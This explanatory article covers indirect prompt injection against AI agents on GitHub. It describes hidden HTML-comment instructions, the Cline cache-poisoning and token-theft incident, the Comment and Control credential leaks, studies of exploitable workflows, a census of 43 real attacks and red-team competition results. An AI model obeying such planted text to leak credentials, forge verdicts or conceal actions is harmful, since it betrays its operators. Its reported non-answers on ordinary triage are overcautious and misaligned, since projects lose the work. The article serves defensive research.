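# Keeping untrusted text out of language-model prompts and logs: interpolation, redaction and replay protection

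## What is untrusted text, and how does it travel from a comment to a model and a log?

Untrusted text is text that someone outside an operator's control can write or change, such as a product review, an incoming email or the title of a bug report. Most software stores such text and shows it to people, but programs built on language models may also act on it. Many projects on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing source code, now run agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools. These tools might include a shell (a command line) or an interface to the repository, the project's store of code and discussion. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, sort these agents by job. Some label new issues (bug reports and requests) or spot duplicates. Others review pull requests (proposed changes to the code), run inside automated test jobs, or write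 changes themselves. All of them read text by people outside the project, and anyone with an account can often start one just by opening an issue.

Engineers must decide what a program should do with a stranger's comment after it arrives and before the agent takes its first action. A small example shows most of the difficulties.

### A bot with three commands

Suppose a project runs a bot that takes commands from comments. "/retest" runs the project's tests again. "/label", followed by one of 12 permitted labels, adds that label to the issue. "/deploy staging" installs the current code on a staging server, which runs a trial copy of the service that the public does not use. GitHub's documentation for agent workflows describes agents that start in the same way, including a code reviewer that runs when someone types "/grumpy" in a comment. The bot needs secrets, which are credentials, such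 as access tokens and keys, that give whoever holds them the power to act. It has a token that can write to the repository and a key for the staging server.

A contributor posts a comment that begins with "/retest". After the command, the comment contains a passage addressed to the bot that the web page does not display. Further down, it includes pasted terminal output with an access key that the contributor never meant to share. The bot later receives the same comment a second time.

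The contributor may or may not have written the hidden passage. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) mention attackers who plant instructions in text on their own web pages, so that visitors who copy the text also copy the instructions. The bot's designer has to plan for both cases, so checking that the contributor is honest does little to show that the comment is safe.

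### What the page shows and what the program receives

People write GitHub comments in Markdown, a notation in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. GitHub converts the Markdown into the page that readers see, leaving out anything inside an HTML comment, a marker that web pages use for notes. GitHub supports hiding text this way and explains how to do it in *Basic writing and formatting syntax*. Nakibly and Babo found that most hidden text on the site is innocent, consisting of notes to human editors, commented-out text and markers for other tools.

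Writers can also hide text in less official ways. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters with no visible shape, and Nakibly and Babo note that one block of them can spell out a whole invisible message. Other Unicode characters change the order in which letters appear. A writer can also hide a mathematical formula by setting it in the background colour.

According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments*, a program that asks for a comment gets the raw Markdown unless it requests a text-only or rendered version. This raw text is the comment body, and it includes whatever the page leaves out. A maintainer (one of the people who run the project) who looks at the example comment sees a command and some terminal output, while the bot also receives the hidden passage. Microsoft (2026) reports finding instructions hidden this way in public repositories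 that used AI agents from several vendors.

### From the comment to the prompt

When the contributor presses the button, GitHub records an event, and the event can reach the bot by two routes.

If the project runs the bot on its own server, GitHub sends it a webhook delivery, a message that reports the event. GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* lists the contents. The headers carry the event type, a unique identifier and, if the project has set up a shared secret, a signature that GitHub computes from the message and that secret. The message itself holds the comment, the issue it belongs to, the repository and the sender. A valid signature is good evidence that the message came from GitHub unaltered, but it is no evidence that the comment is safe, because GitHub signs deliveries regardless of what the comment contains. When GitHub cannot tie an event to a user, it may fill in the sender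 field with a placeholder account called "ghost", and it warns developers to allow for this in any security check.

The other route is a workflow, an automated process that the platform runs when an event occurs. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* specifies that creating, editing or deleting a comment starts a workflow that responds to the comment event, unless the workflow's author narrows the list. So a contributor who fixes a typo in a comment can set the bot off again by accident. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a workflow consists of jobs. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, as a series of steps that execute commands or call reusable components. Every step can use the details of the event, including the comment body, which is available as `github.event.comment.body`.

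By either route, the program now has a record whose fields deserve different amounts of trust. GitHub supplies the comment's numeric identifier, the times of its creation and last update, the author's account and the author's association with the project. The commenter chooses every character of the body. GitHub's *Script injections* advises developers to treat a field as potentially untrusted if its name ends in "body", "title", "message", "label", "email" or one of several similar words. The list includes the names of branches (lines of development), which can contain enough punctuation to carry a shell command.

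The program then inserts the comment body into a template the maintainer has written, which might be a sentence telling the model to carry out the command in the following comment. Inserting a value into a template string is called interpolation, and most of the trouble depends on this step. The result is read as one text, with no built-in record of where the maintainer's words end and the contributor's begin. The maintainer can add quotation marks or a warning line, but those are just more characters in the same string.

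The finished string becomes part of the prompt, which here means all the text a model receives before it answers, from any source. The comment body can also enter the prompt without passing through a template, because an agent with access to the repository can fetch the comment with a tool. A developer who searches the workflow file for the body field will miss this path.

### One stream of tokens

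A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces each new token from the sequence so far. The maintainer's instruction and the contributor's comment are both part of that one sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. Carelessly written programs once built their queries by joining strings, which let an attacker slip a command into, say, a name field. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command. A model has no such separate channel, and in David C's account it only predicts the next token.

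Developers try to mark the difference with tags that label each section of a current model's input as the operator's instructions, the user's message, the output of a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. For the passages of model reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text.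 In this test, the style of the writing affected the result more than the tags did. The test used one conversation and one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers report the same pattern in several models when they tagged user-style text as tool output.

In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by supplying text as data that a model follows as an instruction. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a sentence, followed the instructions in the sentence instead. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that developers were building prompts by joining strings, and compared the attack to SQL injection. He hoped for something like a parameterised query for models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not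 impossible, with the existing architecture.

In early discussions of prompt injection, people assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions where an application will later pick them up and never has to use the application. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. A comment on a repository fits their description closely. The hidden passage in the example is an attempt at indirect prompt injection even if it fails.

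### What the agent can do, and what each stage writes down

An agent acts with the authority of the job that started it. According to Wang and colleagues, it may inherit access to the project's files, the permissions of the workflow's token and credentials for outside services. The contributor in the example may have no right to change any file, but their text goes to a process that can change all of them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. David C argues that a language model is inherently confusable, and that designers should assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. For this bot, that means writing to the repository and deploying to staging. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a real chain of flaws that began with an issue title in an agent's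 prompt and ended in an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline.

The systems that handle the comment may also keep copies of it. The server that receives the webhook delivery may log the whole message. The workflow log shows the commands that each step ran and their output, and in GitHub's example, a pull request title appears there word for word, inside the command that used it. Software that runs agents often saves the prompt, the model's answers and the result of every tool call to help developers debug problems. The access key could easily be in four places by the end of the run. If the contributor deletes the comment, the copies in the project's logs remain.

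David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones are a warning. But anyone who can open such a log can also read the key.

### Three rules

Each of the three awkward things about the example comment has a rule to answer it.

1. *The raw text does not enter the model's prompt.* This answers the hidden passage. Ordinary code searches the comment body for one of the three commands and passes on only what it recognises, so the model, if the job needs one at all, receives "retest" and never the passage.
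2. *No part of the system stores the raw text unredacted.* This answers the access key. Redaction means removing or replacing the sensitive parts of a text before storing or showing it, and it has to happen before the first log entry.
3. *A command that arrives twice takes effect once.* This answers the second delivery. Engineers call such an arrival a replay, whether malice or accident caused it. The signature is no help here, because an exact copy of a genuine message carries a genuine signature.

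A project can follow any one of these and still fail at the others. A bot that keeps every comment away from its model may still write the access key to a log as soon as the webhook delivery arrives, and it may run the tests twice. A second test run wastes some machine time, but a second "/deploy staging" that arrives an hour late could replace the version somebody is trying out.

The rule about prompts is also stricter than common practice. The GitHub documentation that describes slash commands also includes a template that inserts the comment's text into the prompt after a filter removes unauthorised user mentions, malicious links and excess length. GitHub still tells authors to treat user-provided content as untrusted. The stricter rule has almost no drawback for the three commands here, since "/retest" means the same thing whatever text surrounds it. A bot that summarises bug reports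 cannot follow the rule so easily, because some model has to read the report.

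## What goes wrong when a comment is pasted into a prompt?

Programmers made this mistake with databases and shell scripts long before they made it with language models. Both older cases have a fix that works whatever the comment contains, which is to pass the comment separately from the command so that it is never read as part of it. A prompt has no equivalent way to enforce that separation, as following the example comment through all three settings shows.

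### A query and a shell script

Suppose the bot keeps a database of comments and checks whether it already holds this one. If the programmer builds the query by joining strings, with the comment body between quotation marks, the database engine uses the punctuation to determine where the comment ends. SQL uses the apostrophe as a quotation mark, so the value ends at the apostrophe in a word like "don't", and the engine tries to parse the rest of the comment as SQL. This usually causes an error, but someone can write the rest of the comment so that it forms a working command.

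A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the comment separately from the programmer's part of the query. The database engine works out the query's structure from the programmer's part alone before it reads the comment, so nothing the contributor typed can change that structure. David C writes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010, and is now rare because a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

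The shell version of this problem is specific to workflows. A GitHub workflow can contain short shell scripts, and its author can insert details of the event with an expression in double braces, such as `${{ github.event.comment.body }}`. Although the expression looks like a variable, GitHub replaces it with its value before the shell runs the script. The contributor's words are then mixed with the maintainer's, and the shell again relies on punctuation to separate them. The example comment is a hazard here even without its hidden passage, because terminal output tends to be full of quotation marks, dollar signs and semicolons, which all have special meanings in a shell. The runner may therefore try to execute parts of the contributor's test log.

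GitHub's *Code injection*, a help page for the company's code scanner CodeQL, recommends putting the comment in an environment variable, a named value that the system passes to a program when it starts. The script then reads the variable in the shell's own notation, as `"$BODY"`, and the shell works out the script's structure before it fetches the value. The page also shows that if the script reads the variable through `${{ env.BODY }}` instead, GitHub pastes the text in before the shell starts, and the flaw returns. GitHub Security Lab, the company's research group, warned about untrusted text in inline scripts in 2021, but attackers still try to exploit it. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, describes an attempt on 61 public repositories in September 2026.

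### Why neither cure works on a prompt

Both solutions set the structure before the value arrives, so the program can handle the value without interpreting it. The database engine compares the comment with other strings, and the shell passes it to the next command. A model has to interpret the comment to do its task, so there is no earlier stage at which the maintainer's instructions could become final.

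If the maintainer of the example bot moves the comment into an environment variable and builds the prompt from that variable, the shell is safe. But the model still receives the same characters, including the hidden passage.

Google made this half-repair in the repository of Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. In *PromptPwnd*, an investigation by the security company Aikido, Daelman describes a workflow that stored each new issue's title and body in environment variables, then used those variables in the prompt. The agent could run only four shell commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. Its environment also held credentials, including a token that could write to issues and pull requests. On a private copy of the repository, with test credentials, Aikido submitted an issue containing planted instructions, and the model used a permitted command to write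 the credentials into the issue's text. On the public repository, anyone could have read them there, so an attacker would not have needed a server to receive them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Wang and colleagues say that prompt injection works through meaning, while query and script injection work through syntax. An attacker can influence a model with ordinary sentences, but breaking into a query or script takes characters that the parser treats specially, and a programmer can list those. Delimiters and warnings around the comment may make an attack less likely to succeed, but the researchers ignore them when judging whether a workflow is open to attack.

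A popular alternative is to leave the text out of the template. Wang and colleagues suggest putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the issue with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the middle of the maintainer's instructions and lets the agent's software label them as the output of a tool. But the model still reads them, and the gardening experiment by Ye and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the label has much effect, as do Aikido's tests. Daelman reports that when the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code component let any stranger start the job, it was almost always possible to leak a privileged token, even if Claude had fetched the stranger's text itself. The first of the three rules therefore applies to fetched text too.

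### The Cline case, from December to February

The best-documented case so far began on 21 December 2025, when the maintainers of the coding tool Cline added a workflow to sort new issues and write first replies. The workflow ran Anthropic's model Claude through a reusable component called claude-code-action, which by default runs only for people who can write to the repository. Cline's maintainers changed the setting so that anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. Their template put the issue's title into the prompt, and Claude could use a shell, edit files and access the web. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell.

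The triage job had few permissions of its own. Its token allowed it to read the code and write to issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. But all workflows on a repository's main branch share a build cache, which keeps downloaded components between runs to save time. This includes workflows that never use the cache on purpose. Cline's nightly release job took components from the cache and held the credentials for publishing to npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages, and to two marketplaces for editor extensions. Someone who could run code in the triage job could therefore replace a cached component and wait for the release job to run it. The nightly credentials also worked for ordinary releases, because the marketplaces tied them to the publisher and npm tied them to the package.

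Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found this chain and named it Clinejection, reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Khan says he tried three more times over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. He had tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude followed the planted instruction every time. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

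The team deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the credentials.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous release, but the package included a new script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the machine of anyone who installed it. The team published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., so the altered one was the latest release for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the downloads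 at about 4,000. Cline's post-mortem gives no figure. Downloads are only a rough measure of how many people were affected, because automated builds also download packages.

### Where the accounts differ

The accounts disagree about when the attack happened. By Cline's own chronology, the vulnerable workflow had been gone for eight days when the package appeared, so whoever published the package used a token stolen earlier. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) therefore cannot be quite right that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, a timeline that would suggest Khan published too early.

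Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, gives a likely date for the attack. From an archive of public GitHub activity, he recovered a deleted issue, opened on Cline's repository on 28 January (UTC), whose title contained a planted instruction. The wording closely followed tests Khan had run in a repository he had left public. The account that opened the issue had almost the same name as GitHub's own automation, and Khan denies that it was his. Khan separately noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that a tampered cache would cause. Bargury could not recover the code the attacker ran, and Khan himself says only that the triage workflow is the most obvious way in. Still, the dates fit together well, which suggests that the harm came from the weeks in which nobody at Cline answered the report. Khan's public test repository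 probably helped the attacker too.

Sources also disagree about how serious the incident was. Rizwan says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith calls it particularly dangerous to install by stealth, because it has broad access to the machine and runs a permanent background service. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), rates the impact as low because this installation did not include or start the service. Plate and Likhith contradict each other about the service. Nobody disputes that the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

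A smaller discrepancy concerns npm. Cline lists a move to "trusted publishing" among its changes after the incident. With this method, a release job proves its identity each time and needs no stored token. Likhith found that earlier legitimate releases had already used it. Both accounts can be true if the old token still worked alongside the new method, and Rizwan's statement that npm publishing now uses the new method "exclusively" fits this explanation. Plate advises package maintainers to turn off the old tokens when they adopt trusted publishing.

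Snyk advises never putting user-controlled text directly into an agent's prompt. Khan does not mention the pasted title in his remedies for Cline. He tells the team to remove the shell and editing tools, keep cached components out of release jobs, and use separate credentials for nightly builds. Khan's list seems more useful to me for issue triage, because the agent will read the title whether or not it is pasted into the prompt.

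Cline went further than either and removed the AI triage workflows. Rizwan says any future version will be read-only and have no shell.

### The same flaw in three vendors' products

The flaw does not depend on Cline's unusually loose settings. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack he named "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In each case the agent read text from a pull request, issue or comment while it had access to tools and credentials, and the credentials leaked through GitHub itself. All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic blocked one tool, Google added warnings to the prompt, and GitHub classed the problem as a known limitation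 of the architecture. Guan argues that it is hardly a bug, since these agents are meant to read such text. Later work supports him. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs such attacks in live workflows, covering four AI providers. In July, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reported further leaks from Anthropic's default set-up after several rounds of fixes.

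### A search through 13,392 workflows

To find out how common the flaw is, Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 workflows that use AI components, with a method called taint analysis. Their tool marks as tainted every value that an outsider can write, follows it through the workflow, and reports any place where it reaches something sensitive without passing an effective check. It does this without running the workflows, by reading their files and building a graph of how data moves between steps and jobs.

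The tool needs a record of which inputs to each component end up in a prompt and which outputs a model wrote. The researchers used a language model to extract this information from the documentation and code of 1,033 components. They checked 100 of the records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used components in full.

The tool found a path from an outsider's text to something sensitive in 881 workflows. In 362 of these, an effective check kept strangers from using the path, which left 519 reports. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, just under 4% of the workflows they searched. "Exploitable" here is a judgement about the workflow and its settings, and the researchers acknowledge that a path that looks open in the file can be hard to use in practice, for instance because a secret is missing or the job always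 fails. Of the 26 responses they had received from maintainers by the time of writing, 24 accepted the report or fixed the problem.

In 391 of the confirmed cases, an attacker could influence changes on GitHub, such as labels, comments and edits. In 307, including some of the same cases, the path led to a shell or another tool. Shell access is more serious than a wrong label, which is a nuisance, because it may lead to another incident like the one at Cline.

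Most of the dangerous text came from issues:

| Where the untrusted text came from | Confirmed cases | Share of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title or body | 429 | 86.5% |
| Pull request title or body | 50 | 10.1% |
| Comment or review body | 24 | 4.8% |
| Branch or commit details | 18 | 3.6% |

Some workflows use more than one field, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Comment bots may still be risky despite the low figure for comments, which counts vulnerable workflows and doesn't measure how risky each field is once it reaches a model. The figure probably also reflects copying, since 393 of the cases used the same GitHub component, ai-inference, and many came from a single template for summarising new issues.

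Only 21 of the 1,033 components have a built-in check on who started the job. That is about 3% even after excluding the 301 that turned out not to use a language model. Yet 335 of the 362 protected workflows relied at least partly on a built-in check, and only 56 had one that the workflow's author had written. An author can also switch the built-in check off, as Cline's maintainers did.

A caller check covers the person who starts the agent, but not the person who wrote the text it reads. In Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot, an authorized project member had to assign the issue to the agent by hand, but a stranger had written the hidden text in the issue.

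### When the model's answer goes into a script

Wang and colleagues divide their cases into two patterns. In the first, which accounts for 103 cases, untrusted text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may misuse them, as happened at Cline. In the second, which accounts for 419 cases, a model reads the text and writes an answer, and a later script acts on that answer. Twenty-six workflows show both patterns.

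The second pattern can do harm even if the model has no tools. One of GitHub's official starter workflows asked a model to summarise each new issue in a paragraph, then posted the summary as a comment. The model could only produce text, but the next step repeated the old shell flaw by inserting that text into a shell command with a `${{ }}` expression, between single quotation marks. An apostrophe in the summary would end the quoted text, and the shell would read whatever followed as part of the script. A harmless summary containing "doesn't" could break the job, and an attacker who could steer the summary could run commands on the runner.

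In late February 2026, GitHub corrected the template by having the shell read the summary from an environment variable, which fixes the shell part of the problem. Existing copies of a template don't update automatically, though, and 93 of the 519 reports concerned workflows that still had the old version. The corrected workflow also still posts whatever the model wrote, under the project's name, so a stranger may be able to influence what it tells readers.

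*Output from a model that has read untrusted text is therefore itself untrusted.* Daelman goes further and advises treating such output as untrusted code. If the maintainer in the example has one model condense each comment to one line for a second, more powerful agent, the summary may still contain the hidden passage, perhaps reworded, and the access key.

Once tainted text enters a prompt, Wang and colleagues' tool marks everything the model writes in reply as tainted, whether or not the text had any effect. They acknowledge that this over-approximates, and most summaries of most comments are faithful. A designer has little choice, however, because nothing in the output reliably shows which summaries an attacker has influenced. When the study switched this assumption off, the tool found only 103 of the 496 confirmed cases and none of the second pattern.

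Other scanners check what enters the prompt but don't follow the model's output. The researchers ran four of them on the same workflows, two made for prompt injection and two general tools that they supplied with a list of prompt inputs. Each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts and covered between 66 and 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, all of the first pattern. The comparison favors the new tool, because the confirmed cases are all ones it found and the researchers did not set up the general tools to follow a model's output. They also checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 real flaws that their own tool had missed, so 496 is a minimum. A maintainer who gets a clean result from one of the simpler scanners learns very little about what happens to the model's output.

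Ordinary code can check those answers before anything acts on them, but it has to check every part. An example workflow that Google published for its Gemini component asked a model to read a batch of issues and return an issue number and a set of labels for each one. A script then applied the labels. The workflow checked that the labels were permitted, but not that the issue number belonged to the batch, so an instruction planted in one issue could change the labels on another. Google has since fixed this. If the bot with 12 labels ever used a model to choose among them, its code would need to compare the answer with the list of 12 and take the issue number from GitHub's event record. An attacker could then do no more than get the wrong label onto their own issue.

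## How often is this attack tried, and how often does it succeed?

Wang and colleagues confirmed that 496 workflows were exploitable, but this does not show whether anyone is trying to exploit them. In a census published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. They also found 2,238 pieces of hidden text that addressed AI agents for other reasons, mostly from a practice the researchers had not known to look for.

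### Searching for hidden text

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request opened between June and September 2026, about 95 million. For earlier months, and for comments, they used GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site, which added roughly 47.6 million items. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection. The census is therefore close to complete for four months of issues and pull requests but thin for comments, which makes it less informative about bots like the one in the example.

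The first search for attacks checked one month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases and found 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms. Many of these were ordinary English that happened to match. Others were security reports quoting an attack or tests of attack-detection software, so people on GitHub evidently discuss prompt injection far more than they attempt it.

So the researchers looked for concealment instead of wording. In issues, pull requests and comments they extracted the text inside HTML comments. They discarded the routine markers that GitHub apps leave behind, then narrowed down the rest in stages:

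| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from routine markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from a project's own template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed more than half of what the stronger model had kept. If a project supplies a template for new issues, GitHub copies it into each one, including any hidden guidance, which then looks as if the contributor had hidden it.

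Reviewers examined the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They counted a text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests, no matter who wrote the text. They excluded owners testing their own agents, declared security tests that could do no harm, and shell attacks that involved no AI.

Hand review cut the count of attacks from 1,019 to 43. Only 32 of the 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks were real attacks, and the other 11 were items it had put in a milder category. A count of prompt injections that relies on a model's labels alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 or more. The reviewers never saw the items that the models had dropped, so they could not find any attacks among them.

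### The 43 attacks

Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues and four were in pull requests. None were in comments, but the sample included so few comments that this is weak evidence that they are safer.

Attackers tried to steal credentials from the agent's environment in 19 attacks, to get the agent to do some other job for them in 16, and to forge its verdict in eight, for instance by making a triage agent report that an issue had passed a check. The count of 16 is inflated because a single account filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories on one day, asking any agent that took on the work to promote the account first.

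Many attackers chose their targets with some care. In 24 cases the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually the one that sorted new issues. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's workflow files.

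Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to confirm that a test worked, and several of the targeted projects pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks anyway, since such a service can receive a real secret as easily as a fake one. Most of the accounts were not throwaways. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of posting.

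On 10 November 2026 the researchers fetched all 43 items again. Thirty-four were still online with the hidden text intact, one had changed, and eight were gone. Seven of the eight were the self-promoting issues, which disappeared when their owner deleted the repositories. Of the projects attacked by someone other than their owner, only Microsoft's wassette had removed the text. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but a closed issue keeps its text, and an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

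The average rate of one in 3.3 million is a poor guide for any particular project. At that rate, a project that receives 1,000 issues a year would be attacked less than once every 3,000 years. Google's Gemini CLI received four attacks between March and August 2026. Judging by the numbers GitHub assigned to those issues, people opened about 7,300 issues and pull requests on the project in that time. Its rate was therefore very roughly one in 2,000.

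### Notes that projects leave for their own agents

Attacks make up 2% of the 2,281 findings. Another 345 findings are defensive, such as a line in a pull request form telling a contributor's agent to leave one section for a human. Another 374 steer what an agent writes, often by setting the language or tone of a team's AI reviewer. The remaining 1,519, two thirds of the total, are notes that projects leave for their own agents.

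In one project in the census, several agents work through the same list of issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a comment with a hidden claim giving its name and the time. It waits eight seconds, rereads the thread, and leaves the issue alone if another agent's claim came first. The comment threads thus serve as both a message board and a lock. Other notes record how far a job has got, or route an issue to a particular agent.

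The researchers kept a note in this group only if they had good evidence that an AI agent or its supporting software read it. A model read 986 of the notes, and a script in the agent's software read the other 533. The rate rose from 1.9 notes per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September. Five projects wrote 56% of the notes. The typical project that uses them is small and new, with a single star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark).

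These notes are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. A program that searches the thread for a certain string will match a stranger's copy as well as the original, unless it also checks who wrote the comment.

A forged note that claims an issue would waste some time. But 47 of the notes, in 10 projects, record that somebody approved a change, that the change is ready to merge, or that a check was skipped. If the reader of such a note trusts it, a stranger could approve their own code by copying a line from an earlier thread. Scripts read at least 32 of the 47, so a forger would not have to mislead a model, and keeping untrusted text out of the prompt would not help.

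Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read these notes check the author, so the 47 are only possible vulnerabilities. They also found no attack that copied a note a project had used. The closest case was an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository, where an outsider posed as project staff and addressed the triage agent, but in an invented format.

### The same attacks against five models

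The researchers tested each of the 43 attacks on five current models. They told each model to act as the kind of agent the attack targeted and gave it four tools, for running shell commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were mock-ups that only recorded the model's requests. Each model saw each item twice, once as raw Markdown and once with the HTML comments removed. The researchers counted a model as following the attack only if it took the planted action on the raw version but not on the stripped one.

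| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer, HTML comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed seven attacks fully and one in part. Forged verdicts worked best on it, in four of eight cases, compared with four of 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures happened when it was acting as a triage agent. This matters because a maintainer would want a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

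Size may not be the whole explanation, though. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests with attacks hidden in content that agents process. These attacks succeeded slightly less often against Luna (2.94%) than against the larger Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%). A model's rank evidently depends a good deal on which attacks the testers use.

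No model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This confirms that the hidden text caused the eight failures, but the result was almost certain because every attack in the set was inside an HTML comment. Removing HTML comments would not stop a visible instruction, such as the issue title that probably began the Cline incident. The census excluded visible text, so it would not have counted that title. Removing the comments would also delete the 1,519 notes that projects write to their own agents, along with the defensive notes.

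Claude Opus gave no answer in just over half of its runs, which blocked the attack but also left the issue unsorted or the code unreviewed. In six cases it gave no answer even to the stripped version, so something in the visible text was apparently enough to cause this. The rate of non-answers is probably much lower on ordinary issues than on these. Still, someone who only wanted to disrupt a project might be able to stop its agent from handling a thread by planting an attack that was bound to fail.

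The test was also small. Even at face value, no successes in 43 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and 11 of the 43 tries used copies of the same issue. Each model gave only one response to each version of an item, so an attack that needed several steps was judged on its first step. The models' instructions were generic and lacked any defences the real projects had added.

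### A competition with prize money

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes for successful attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, a little over 3%.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. Each specified an ordinary task for the agent, a place where the attacker could write, and a harmful action the attacker had to cause. In the coding scenarios, for example, the attacker might control a code comment or the description of a pull request. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They could try as often as they liked, but the agent took only one turn in each attempt, so they could not build up an attack over several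 turns.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer concealed it from the user.

The attack succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 were 1.0%, 1.3% and 4.8%. More capable models were not reliably safer. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a hard science test but quite different attack success rates. Across all models, attacks succeeded least often in coding scenarios, at 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents using other kinds of tools.

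The success rate per attempt understates how vulnerable the better models were. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

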